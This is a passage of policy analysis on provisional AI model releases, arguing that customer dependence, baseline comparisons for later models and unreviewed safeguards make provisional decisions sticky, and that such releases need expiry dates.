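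A released model also becomes harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people do a task themselves or with AI, copy their more successful peers, and lose skill when they rely on AI. In it, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population dependent on AI after the advantage has gone. Nobody has tested this on a real model release. If it holds, a company that withdraws a model after a cheap trial period may leave its customers unable to do the work without it.

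A released model can also become the standard for judging the next one. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that its safeguards brought the risks down to the level of models already in use across the industry. The EU Code lets a company skip external evaluation of a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. These comparisons are reasonable if the earlier model passed a full audit, but if it was released provisionally and nobody finished the audit, the same risks can go unchecked in each later model.

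Provisional safeguards also tend to stay in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might loosen the protections on Opus 4 if the model proved less capable than feared, but it set no date for deciding. If it had never reviewed them, the protections would have blocked some users' harmless requests for longer than necessary. Forgetting to review a provisional release could do much more harm, so an expiry date is more important for a provisional release than for a provisional safeguard.
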